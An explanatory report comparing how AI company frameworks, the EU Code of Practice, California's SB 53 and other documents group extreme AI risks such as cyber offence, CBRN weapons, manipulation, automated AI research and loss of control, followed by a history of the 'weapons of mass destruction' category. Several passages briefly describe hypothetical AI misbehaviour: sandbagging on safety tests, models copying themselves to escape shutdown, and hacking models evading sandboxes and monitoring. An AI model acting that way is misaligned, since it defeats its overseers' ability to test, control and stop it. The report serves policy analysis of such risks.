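# Extreme-risk categories in AI governance documents: how cyber, weapons and dual-use science risks are grouped

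## The documents and the terms they use

A general-purpose AI model is software that can perform many different tasks, such as writing computer code, summarising a contract or answering questions about chemistry. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *General-purpose AI models*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the legal definition from the European Union's AI Act. Under this definition, a model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be something that other firms can build into their own products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research before they reach the market.

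AI companies and the governments that oversee them keep short lists of the worst harms they want to prevent. Most of these lists put cyberattacks alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Terms for these harms include "catastrophic," "severe" and "systemic" risks, and "extreme risk" here covers them all.

A list is needed partly because models learn their abilities from patterns in very large amounts of text and other data, rather than having engineers write them in by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, notes that even developers often find it hard to predict which new abilities a model will acquire. Useful and harmful abilities also tend to arrive together. For example, a model that writes working software can help to write malware.

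Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, also justified it by cost in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Strong protections are expensive, and most models do not need them, so a developer or regulator names a dangerous ability in advance and commits to particular protections if a model turns out to have it. Karnofsky's example concerns the risk that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so let more people make such weapons. The "tripwire" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success. Past that point, the developer has to wait unless it can deploy the model so that a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and store it so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain a copy.

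The appeal is partly political. People can accept the same commitment whether they expect the ability next year or never, since sceptics expect it to require little more than testing. But the scheme only works for abilities that somebody has thought to name.

### Where the phrase "extreme risks" comes from

As a technical term in this field, "extreme risks" goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper about testing AI models. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Developers already tested their models for problems such as bias and untruthfulness, but very few tests covered catastrophic harm. Regulating AI by where people use it, as the draft AI Act of the time largely did, also seemed insufficient, because a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could pose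 risks even in a seemingly harmless setting.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme harm as harm that would be extremely large in scale, even relative to how widely the model was in use. Harm could meet this definition through its size, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or through disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments.

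The paper then narrowed the subject to two sources of harm: misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, and misalignment, where the model applies its abilities harmfully without anybody intending it. It left out structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. It also left out models that are simply bad at an important job, because ordinary accuracy tests already deal with incompetence. The boundary of "extreme risk" in this paper therefore partly follows what a laboratory can learn by examining a model. The paper called the omitted harms important, so leaving them out does not imply that they are small.

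Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities, meaning things a model can do, and described the list as non-exhaustive: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether somebody is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to break out and run copies of itself). Several of these harm nobody on their own. The researchers expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities.

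The list has no separate entry for CBRN. It groups all weapons under one heading and gives a bioweapon as the example. Hacking already appears twice, once as a means of attack for people and once as something a self-proliferating model might use to escape through a software vulnerability or raise money with ransomware.

### Four kinds of document

The lists appear in documents of very different force, and it matters a good deal who wrote them.

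Companies write their own frameworks and can revise them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the first company piloted a framework in September 2023, after a proposal from METR. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. A typical framework lists the abilities the company will test for and the protections it will add if a model has them, and often the conditions under which it would halt deployment or development. Bengio and colleagues report that no standardised external audits exist, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

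Statutes come from legislatures and bind everyone they cover. The AI Act entered into force in 2024. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of the most capable models to write and publish a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer still drafts most of the content but is now legally required to follow it.

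A code of practice fills in the detail of a statute. The AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it leaves much of the detail open. Independent experts drafted a code to help companies meet such duties, and it was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool. It is less voluntary than a company's own framework, because the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must do so by other adequate means, according to the Act's recitals as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025.

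International statements are the weakest in law. Governments issue them jointly, often at summits, and they bind nobody. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the best known; in it the signatories stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and they mentioned misuse, control and cybersecurity. Statements can still have effects. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the series of reports that Bengio chairs, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. (The Seoul promise is a slightly awkward case: companies made it, on a stage that governments had built.)

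A single company may have to write for several of these regimes at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to meet California's statute and the EU code. OpenAI still keeps its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so "OpenAI's list" could refer to either document.

The word "systemic" is more confusing. OpenAI uses it to cover both what California calls catastrophic risk and what the EU calls systemic risk. In the AI Act, it refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as changes in the labour market, and classify cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use instead. A reader who assumes the word means the same thing in each document could easily mistake a difference in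 terminology for a disagreement about the risks.

### The vocabulary

A category is one entry in a document's list of risks, such as "cyber offence" in OpenAI's legal framework. A domain is the subject matter of a risk. The domains in this report are biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber; a risk from an engineered virus, for example, belongs to the biological domain. Categories often don't correspond to single domains. CBRN is one category that covers four domains, while "loss of control" has no particular domain, since a model that escapes its operators' control might do damage by hacking or in some other way.

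A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what help from a model. In one of Meta's threat models, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill acquires enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological procedures. Threat models come before most other steps in managing risk. For example, Google DeepMind first works out the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifies the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways.

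That minimum becomes a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, is met by a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The EU code requires signatories to define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. In 2025 several developers applied stronger protections because they could not rule out that a model had passed a threshold, so their announcements are not proof that novices can now build weapons.

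Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available. If a novice with a model completes a laboratory procedure that a novice with a search engine cannot, the difference is uplift. Its size depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Some companies instead assess marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Because this baseline shifts as new models are released, a series of models could each add a little risk without any of them standing out, even if the total increase since 2021 were large.

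Measuring uplift is also hard. In Karnofsky's idealised experiment, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise try to produce and release a weapon, half with the model and half without. Nobody can run this experiment, but researchers can use a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory difficulties, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat to learn where advice helps most. The most common tests when Karnofsky wrote were much simpler, such as asking the model chemistry and biology questions. A poor score on those is decent evidence that the model could not replace an expert, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could, because answering questions is easier than coaching someone through the work.

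A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with growing a pathogen. Developers also have to protect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a model, as when a criminal has one write ransomware. Loss of control is harm from a model acting in ways its developer or user cannot direct, change or stop, such as copying itself to an outside server to escape a shutdown. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for situations with no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI's definition covers any inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes autonomous conduct that would amount to extortion or theft if a human did it. An incident that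 engineers ended within an hour could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not the one used by Bengio and colleagues.

### Likelihood, severity and causal pathway

The AI Act, whose definitions Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* sets out, treats risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It is worth keeping the two apart. Suppose that one event has a one in ten chance of killing 100 people, and another has a one in ten thousand chance of killing 100,000. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases:

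0.1 × 100 = 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10

A hospital system could cope with 100 deaths but might collapse under 100,000. Analysts call the risk from rare but very large events tail risk, and the average alone does not show it.

Risks also differ in their causal pathway, the chain of steps from a model's output or action to the harm. Two risks could match in likelihood and severity and still need different safeguards. If the harm requires someone to buy laboratory materials, a control on sales may stop it regardless of the model's output, but that safeguard isn't available when the output is itself the attack code.

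A category name doesn't specify how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, or how a model would contribute to it. "Cyber offence" could refer to a nuisance or to an attack on a power grid, and the term doesn't indicate how likely either is. The model might advise a criminal, run an intrusion by itself, or plant subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant. "CBRN" doesn't necessarily imply intent to harm, since OpenAI's category includes accidents as well as attacks.

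Capability thresholds mostly specify the pathway to harm and its severity, and largely leave out its likelihood. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. This is a reasonable rule for a cautious developer, but it does not address how many people would try to cause such harm. Company frameworks have mostly taken the same approach. Bengio and colleagues point out that these frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

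## Which risks the documents list together

The plainest list of extreme risks comes from four US senators, who named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a proposal for federal oversight of the most advanced models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, describes it as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with "extreme risks" from AI.

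The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), uses those four terms at almost every step. The proposal covered future models that needed more than 10^26 computing operations to train (a figure from Executive Order 14110) and that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would have had to notify a federal body before training such a model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and get a licence before releasing it. The licence evaluation would have considered only those safeguards. The body's staff would have included experts in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and nuclear security.

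A short list can therefore decide a lot. A model with good safeguards in all four areas and a tendency to slip out of its operators' control would apparently have got its licence. The senators were mainly worried about people: foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated criminals. They did want the federal body to report new risks to Congress, so the list could have grown. (AGORA's database marks the framework as enacted. It was only a proposal, and the senators invited comments on it until 17 May.)

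International statements from the same period grouped the risks differently. At Bletchley in November 2023, governments said they were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which advanced models might amplify. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers singled out chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, and models that evade human oversight.

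### The lists in late 2026

Company lists have changed several times since then. The table below uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to satisfy regulators. OpenAI's voluntary framework is the oldest of the company documents, but OpenAI still uses it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI applied the framework's cybersecurity category to a forthcoming model.

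| Document | Version or date | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate framework (proposal) | 16 April 2024 | Biological; chemical; cyber; nuclear |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | *Tracked:* Biological and Chemical; Cybersecurity; AI Self-improvement. *Research:* Long-range Autonomy; Sandbagging; Autonomous Replication and Adaptation; Undermining Safeguards; Nuclear and Radiological |
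| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyber offense; CBRN; Harmful manipulation; Loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production; Novel chemical/biological weapons production; Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; Automated R&D in key domains |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage and loss of control |
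| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; Cyber; Harmful Manipulation; Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, in use by April 2026 | Chemical & Biological; Cybersecurity; Loss of Control |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; unsupervised conduct that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control |

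The number of entries in a row is a poor measure of how many separate harms a document covers. Anthropic's policy has four entries, but two of them concern the same weapons. One covers help to people with a basic technical background, and the other covers help to a well-resourced team that lacks a world-class specialist. OpenAI's eight entries include sandbagging, which means performing worse on a safety test than in real use. Sandbagging injures nobody directly, but it is listed because it could make every other test misleading.

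OpenAI divides its risk categories into two levels. It measures its models against Tracked Categories before each major release and prepares safeguards for them. For Research Categories, it is still developing tests and threat models. OpenAI lists biological weapons at the first level and nuclear weapons at the second, and only the biological entry has thresholds.

The EU Code's four listed risks are a minimum, since signatories must also look for other systemic risks. One developer's framework, hosted by METR (2025), has already adopted the same four as its "primary risk categories".

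### Biological weapons on every list, nuclear weapons on some

Every row of the table covers biological and chemical weapons. The wider industry looks similar. METR's December 2025 comparison sets out the threat models in twelve company policies, and counting through them gives the following:

| Threat model | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons, in some form | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 |
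| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomy | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 |

All ten policies with a cyber entry also include biological weapons, so the pairing is close to universal. Naver's policy mentions biochemical weapons but has no separate cyber entry. Cohere's policy is the real outlier. It concerns malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure computer code, and METR observes that Cohere and NVIDIA both emphasise risks specific to particular uses rather than catastrophe alone. (If malware counts as a cyberattack, the cyber total rises to eleven.)

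These are counts of the policies that cover each subject, which is a fairly low bar. Only nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds. The edition also predates three of the versions in the table above. Substituting only the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Meta lowers the cyber total to nine and raises the loss-of-control total to seven.

The eleven policies that listed weapons risks differed in which weapons they covered. Six covered all four CBRN domains. OpenAI, Meta and Naver named chemical and biological weapons, and Magic and G42 named only biological ones.

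Companies have also changed the scope of their weapons categories in opposite directions. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, had four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). By the third version, in September 2025, biosecurity had widened to CBRN. OpenAI narrowed its tracked category to biology and chemistry and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, largely because nobody can study nuclear weapons development properly without classified information. In March 2025 Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes, but its 2026 policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for radiological or nuclear ones.

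China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, extends the weapons group to missiles, which it lists in the same entry as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

A CBRN category can also cover less than its name suggests. OpenAI's legal framework has a CBRN category, but the middle tier concerns only known biological or chemical threats, and the top tier concerns novel agents and the automated production of biological threats. No tier describes a nuclear or radiological ability. Chemistry also gets less attention than the name implies, because under the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of what a company tests, since one company could claim to cover CBRN while testing for little besides biology, and another could do nearly the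 same work and claim only biology.

### Manipulation leaves one list and joins others

Persuasion was one of the nine capabilities on the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues, and OpenAI's first framework tracked it as a category. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, in the same revision that set five conditions for a Tracked Category. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe, and it must be either immediate or without a feasible remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of 2021.

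OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, such as standards for showing where content came from, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. Dropping persuasion from the framework meant that a very persuasive model would no longer trigger the framework's commitments on testing and release. OpenAI kept other protections, including investigations of influence operations and a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

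By contrast, the EU Code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks three months later. Google DeepMind added the category in September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the new category covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree little about the facts. Google DeepMind notes that harm from manipulation would probably unfold more slowly and that social defences against it are viable. Those observations would count against the category under OpenAI's fifth condition, but Google DeepMind used them only to argue against very costly security for a model's weights, and kept manipulation as a category. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. So the companies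 mostly disagree about whether a list should contain only risks that call for strong protections before release, or also risks that a company is still learning to assess.

OpenAI returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which has a harmful manipulation category, although the *Preparedness Framework* still has none. The EU Code mentions manipulation and California's law doesn't, so the Code is almost certainly why OpenAI added the category. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the other three categories but is still developing an approach for this one, and it sets out no tiers of manipulative ability. It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is close to what it argued when it dropped persuasion.

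The definitions don't quite match, either. OpenAI's entry covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns changes in belief over the course of interactions with the model. Suppose a propagandist has a model write ten thousand posts, and voters read them on social media without talking to the model. This is clearly an influence operation in OpenAI's sense, but it probably wouldn't meet Google DeepMind's threshold, which seems to be meant for models that persuade people in conversation.

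### Automated research and loss of control

While manipulation was being added and removed, the automation of AI research became a common entry. Google DeepMind listed it from the start. Anthropic added a threshold for it in October 2024. The same revision demoted autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help) from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation. OpenAI had a single Model Autonomy category until 2025, when it split off self-improvement as a Tracked Category and made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication Research Categories.

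The companies list automated AI research alongside weapons such as nerve agents, although a model that designs better models does not hurt anyone by doing so. They include it because it could make the other risks arrive before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic argues that automated AI research alone could accelerate progress until all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Google DeepMind describes the capability as a risk factor that cuts across misuse, misalignment and wider effects on society.

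Automated research is also hard to define. Anthropic's threshold covers several domains, with energy, robotics and weapons development as examples, but its evaluations concentrate on AI for now. The policy treats the threshold as met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly connected with automation. Anthropic rewrote the definition twice within five months of overhauling the policy in February 2026, so an entry can keep its name while the risk it covers changes. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed flat because other sources of progress had weakened.

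Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code lists automated research as a separate risk. OpenAI's legal framework places self-improvement under loss of control, which is now the usual heading for risks that need no malicious person. Meta's frameworks show the spread of this heading most clearly. The first covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Meta describes loss of control as a new section in the updated version. Fortune (2026) dates the launch of Muse Spark, Meta's first model under the revised framework, to 8 April 2026. By July, Meta was reporting on all three areas. In its evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 (2026), its researchers could not rule out "high risk" capabilities in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity, and rated loss of control "moderate or lower". Those ratings describe the model without safeguards, and Meta released it after concluding that its safeguards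 had reduced the risk in every area.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One addresses loss of control and covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control. Another covers CBRN attacks that would do significant harm on a smaller scale. The framework has no Tracked Capability Level for cyber.

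### Cyber without a threshold

Almost every list includes cyber, but what the listing commits a company to varies. OpenAI makes cyber a Tracked Category with two thresholds, Google DeepMind sets one threshold, and Anthropic's voluntary policy has had none.

METR listed cyber operations among the threat models in Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Under that version, Anthropic monitored cyber operations without a formal threshold, whereas CBRN weapons and AI research had two thresholds each. The current policy has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. However, Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53, published in December 2025, includes cyber offence as a category. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the framework was the first such plan from a major AI company.

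The policy's scope is a likely explanation. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and explicitly declines to adopt the definition in any statute. It wants the policy to stay focused on the risks it prioritises most and leaves other legal duties to separate documents. A cyberattack could be bad enough to matter under California law without reaching that level. Still, an employee or outside critic can check whether the company met its plans for a biological threshold but can't do the same for hacking, because this policy states no level of hacking ability that would call for stronger protections.

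Anthropic's advice to legislators has put more weight on cyber risks over time. Its 2025 proposal for a federal transparency law gave CBRN harms and harms from misaligned models as its examples of serious risks. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes obligations for four risk categories, including offensive cyber operations, biological weapons and loss of control. The company now wants a law to require testing for cyber risks, although its own voluntary policy sets no threshold for them.

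### What counts as a cyberattack in California

The lists in the table group cyber with CBRN, but the wording of SB 53 shows that "cyber" doesn't refer to the same risk in every list.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to very large harm in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or committing, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

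The statute's phrase about human oversight describes the conduct, and a cyberattack is one form that conduct may take. On the natural reading, a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful supervision, so helping a person carry one out is not enough. For a CBRN weapon, however, the statute describes helping a person.

Suppose a criminal group has a model find a flaw in a hospital network's software and write the code to exploit it. The group's members study the code, choose when to attack and run the attack themselves, and many patients die. The incident appears to fall outside all three clauses, however many people it kills, because the model's expert-level assistance was with a cyberattack and people supervised the conduct throughout. If the model had given the group the same quality of help with a pathogen, the CBRN clause would apply.

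The case is harder if the group gives the model a target and leaves it to work alone for a week. A human chose the goal, but nobody watched or intervened while the model broke in. The conduct could well lack "meaningful" supervision, though that would largely depend on how a court interpreted the word. The clearest case is one with no criminal involved, where a developer gives a model an ordinary task and the model attacks an outside system on its own.

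Cyberattack as the statute defines it is therefore closely related to loss of control. Company frameworks treat cyber risk mainly as a form of misuse. Google DeepMind's cyber domain concerns models *assisting* in an attack, and the middle tier of OpenAI's cyber offence category describes a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The EU Code also concerns help to malicious actors. All of these would cover the group that ran the hospital attack by hand.

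OpenAI's legal framework shows how the Californian and European wordings fit together. Its definition of loss of control repeats the statute's clauses on evading control and on crimes by a model, but leaves out the word "cyberattack". OpenAI instead put cyberattacks in a separate category, defined broadly enough to include attacks by humans.

Companies also worry about the autonomous case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns that a capable hacking model that could also act alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, compromising its ability to manage every other risk. A model at the "High" cyber level therefore needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that only the cyber category triggers such safeguards. In OpenAI's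 framework, "cyber" thus covers both a person using a model and a model acting alone, while in SB 53 it covers only a model acting alone.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, similarly covered harm from CBRN weapons and harm from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Its definition of harm did not name cyberattacks, so a cyberattack by a model would have counted only if it qualified as one of those crimes. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law.

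## Weapons of mass destruction as a category, and whether cyberattacks belong in it

Diplomats assembled the group of weapons that AI companies call CBRN in 1948, under the name "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD), largely to divide work between committees. The United Nations already had a commission for atomic energy, and its Commission for Conventional Armaments defined WMD to establish which weapons fell outside its own work.

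*A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century* (Mauroni, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definition, which covers atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. The definition also covers any future weapon that is as destructive as the atomic bomb or another weapon on the list.

The listed weapons work in different ways. A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms, while a radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons infect them or use a toxin that a living thing produces. The delegates grouped these weapons by the scale of harm they expected, and the open clause applies the same test to new weapons. On a plain reading of the clause's last few words, a new weapon only has to match a lethal chemical weapon,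 not the atomic bomb.

Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, found that for decades, until around the 1991 Gulf War, "weapons of mass destruction" almost always referred to nuclear weapons alone. President Kennedy used a version of the phrase for the missiles in Cuba. By 1989, President George H. W. Bush seemed to have mainly chemical weapons in mind. President Clinton's 1998 national security strategy used "WMD" 31 times.

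The label CBRN became common at about the same time, when American officials were worrying about terrorists. The armed forces had used the term "NBC" for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The new label added radiological weapons, which a terrorist might find easier to make than a nuclear bomb. Some agencies later added an E for explosives.

### A pressure cooker as a weapon of mass destruction

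American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction differently. Section 2332a of title 18 of the US Code includes chemical, biological and radiation weapons, and also any "destructive device", which another section defines to include ordinary explosive and incendiary bombs, grenades and mines. Federal prosecutors therefore charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using weapons of mass destruction at the 2013 Boston Marathon, where two homemade pressure-cooker bombs killed three people.

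| Definition or label | Nuclear | Radiological | Chemical and biological | Ordinary explosives | Open to new kinds of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN definition, 1948 | Yes | Yes | Lethal ones | No | Yes, if comparable in destructive effect |
| NBC | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CBRNE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 18 USC 2332a | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

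None of these mentions computers. American prosecutors charge hackers under section 1030 of the same title, which allows a life sentence for an attacker who knowingly or recklessly causes death. The law can thus punish a lethal cyberattack about as severely as a bombing without classifying the malware as a weapon of mass destruction.

Seth Carus, one of Mauroni's co-authors, counted 20 definitions of WMD within the US government. The Defense and State Departments use a fixed list of chemical and biological agents plus nuclear weapons, while the FBI includes any chemical or biological substance used to harm people, as well as high explosives. Franklin complained in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* that agencies nevertheless treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE as near synonyms, which risks misleading politicians and emergency workers.

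The confusion causes practical problems. Mauroni and colleagues point out that the FBI and the Justice Department speak of WMD threats when someone tries to get ricin, often in the form of mashed castor beans, although such cases could not plausibly cause mass casualties. Legislators who hear "WMD" may imagine something much worse. The opposite mistake is possible too. The Chemical Weapons Convention clearly covered the Syrian government's chlorine bombs, but the United States did not press Syria to give up chlorine as it had with sarin and mustard gas.

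### The case against the category

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky criticized the category in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998). He compared the weapons by how much they destroy, whether anyone can defend against them, and what an army or a terrorist could do with them.

A nuclear weapon can multiply the explosive power of a military payload by up to a million. Weight for weight, a biological weapon might be comparably lethal, but only if the agent spread widely over an exposed population, and weather or poor dispersal could easily spoil the attack. Panofsky considered chemical weapons many orders of magnitude less lethal. He thought it misleading to count them as weapons of mass destruction and suggested "weapons of terror" as one alternative.

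His argument about defence is more interesting, because it doesn't depend only on the size of the explosion. In the Second World War, British air defences shot down roughly one in ten attacking aircraft. That sounds poor, but the losses compound over ten raids:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

Defences against conventional bombing can destroy about two thirds of an attacking force over ten raids, and London survived such bombing, though badly damaged. Against large nuclear warheads, a defence that stops nine in ten attackers still fails, because a single warhead getting through would destroy most of a city. Masks, protective clothing and sometimes vaccines give people a real chance of surviving chemical and biological attacks. A government that treats "WMD defence" as one task is therefore combining several problems, at least one of which probably has no technical solution.

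The order of concern changes when the attacker is a terrorist. Panofsky thought it very hard for a group to build a nuclear weapon secretly without a state's help. The science behind chemical and biological weapons, however, was widely known, and most of the ingredients had legitimate uses. He called these weapons, particularly biological ones, a clear danger as terrorist tools, although generals had good reason to doubt their value in battle.

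Panofsky also worried that calling nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all "weapons of mass destruction" could help justify nuclear threats. The United States had given up chemical and biological weapons, so it could not threaten to retaliate with them. If the three were treated as equivalent, a nuclear threat could seem like a natural reply to a chemical one, and that would give other states a reason to want nuclear weapons too. He believed that nuclear weapons should serve only to deter nuclear attack.

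He had written that some uses of nuclear weapons by the five recognised nuclear states remained legal. A letter to the editor in Arms Control Today, *The 1996 ICJ Opinion and the Legality of Nuclear Weapons* (1998), objected that the International Court of Justice had found their use generally illegal and had only been unable to decide about extreme self-defence. This correction narrows the legal gap between nuclear weapons and chemical and biological weapons, but a gap remains. Treaties ban even the possession of chemical and biological weapons. A treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

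The US government then justified invading Iraq largely by citing chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist. George Perkovich, a nuclear-policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, criticised the category in 2004. In *The End of “WMD”*, his colleague Cirincione (2005) said the new edition of their reference book, *Deadly Arsenals*, would drop the phrase because it "confuses officials, befuddles the public" and justifies policies that more precise language would not support. Enemark also argued for abandoning the term because it had become a political tag "laden with moral condemnation".

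### The case for keeping it

Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* accepts much of this but still defends the term. He argues that governments treat these weapons differently from others, with unusually good results. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty also restrict weapons of mass destruction as a category without defining them, so where a state may put a new weapon can depend on whether it counts as one.

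He also doubts that precise labels help. CBRN includes radiological weapons, which pose little risk of immediate harm and which he would rather call weapons of mass disruption. A label based on physical properties also puts someone who throws acid in the same class as a state with a chemical arsenal. And it offers no way to judge a weapon that nobody has invented yet, whereas the 1948 definition at least supplies a test. (Kallenborn dates the definition to 1946. The General Assembly did call for the elimination of weapons "adaptable to mass destruction" that year, but the definition came two years later.)

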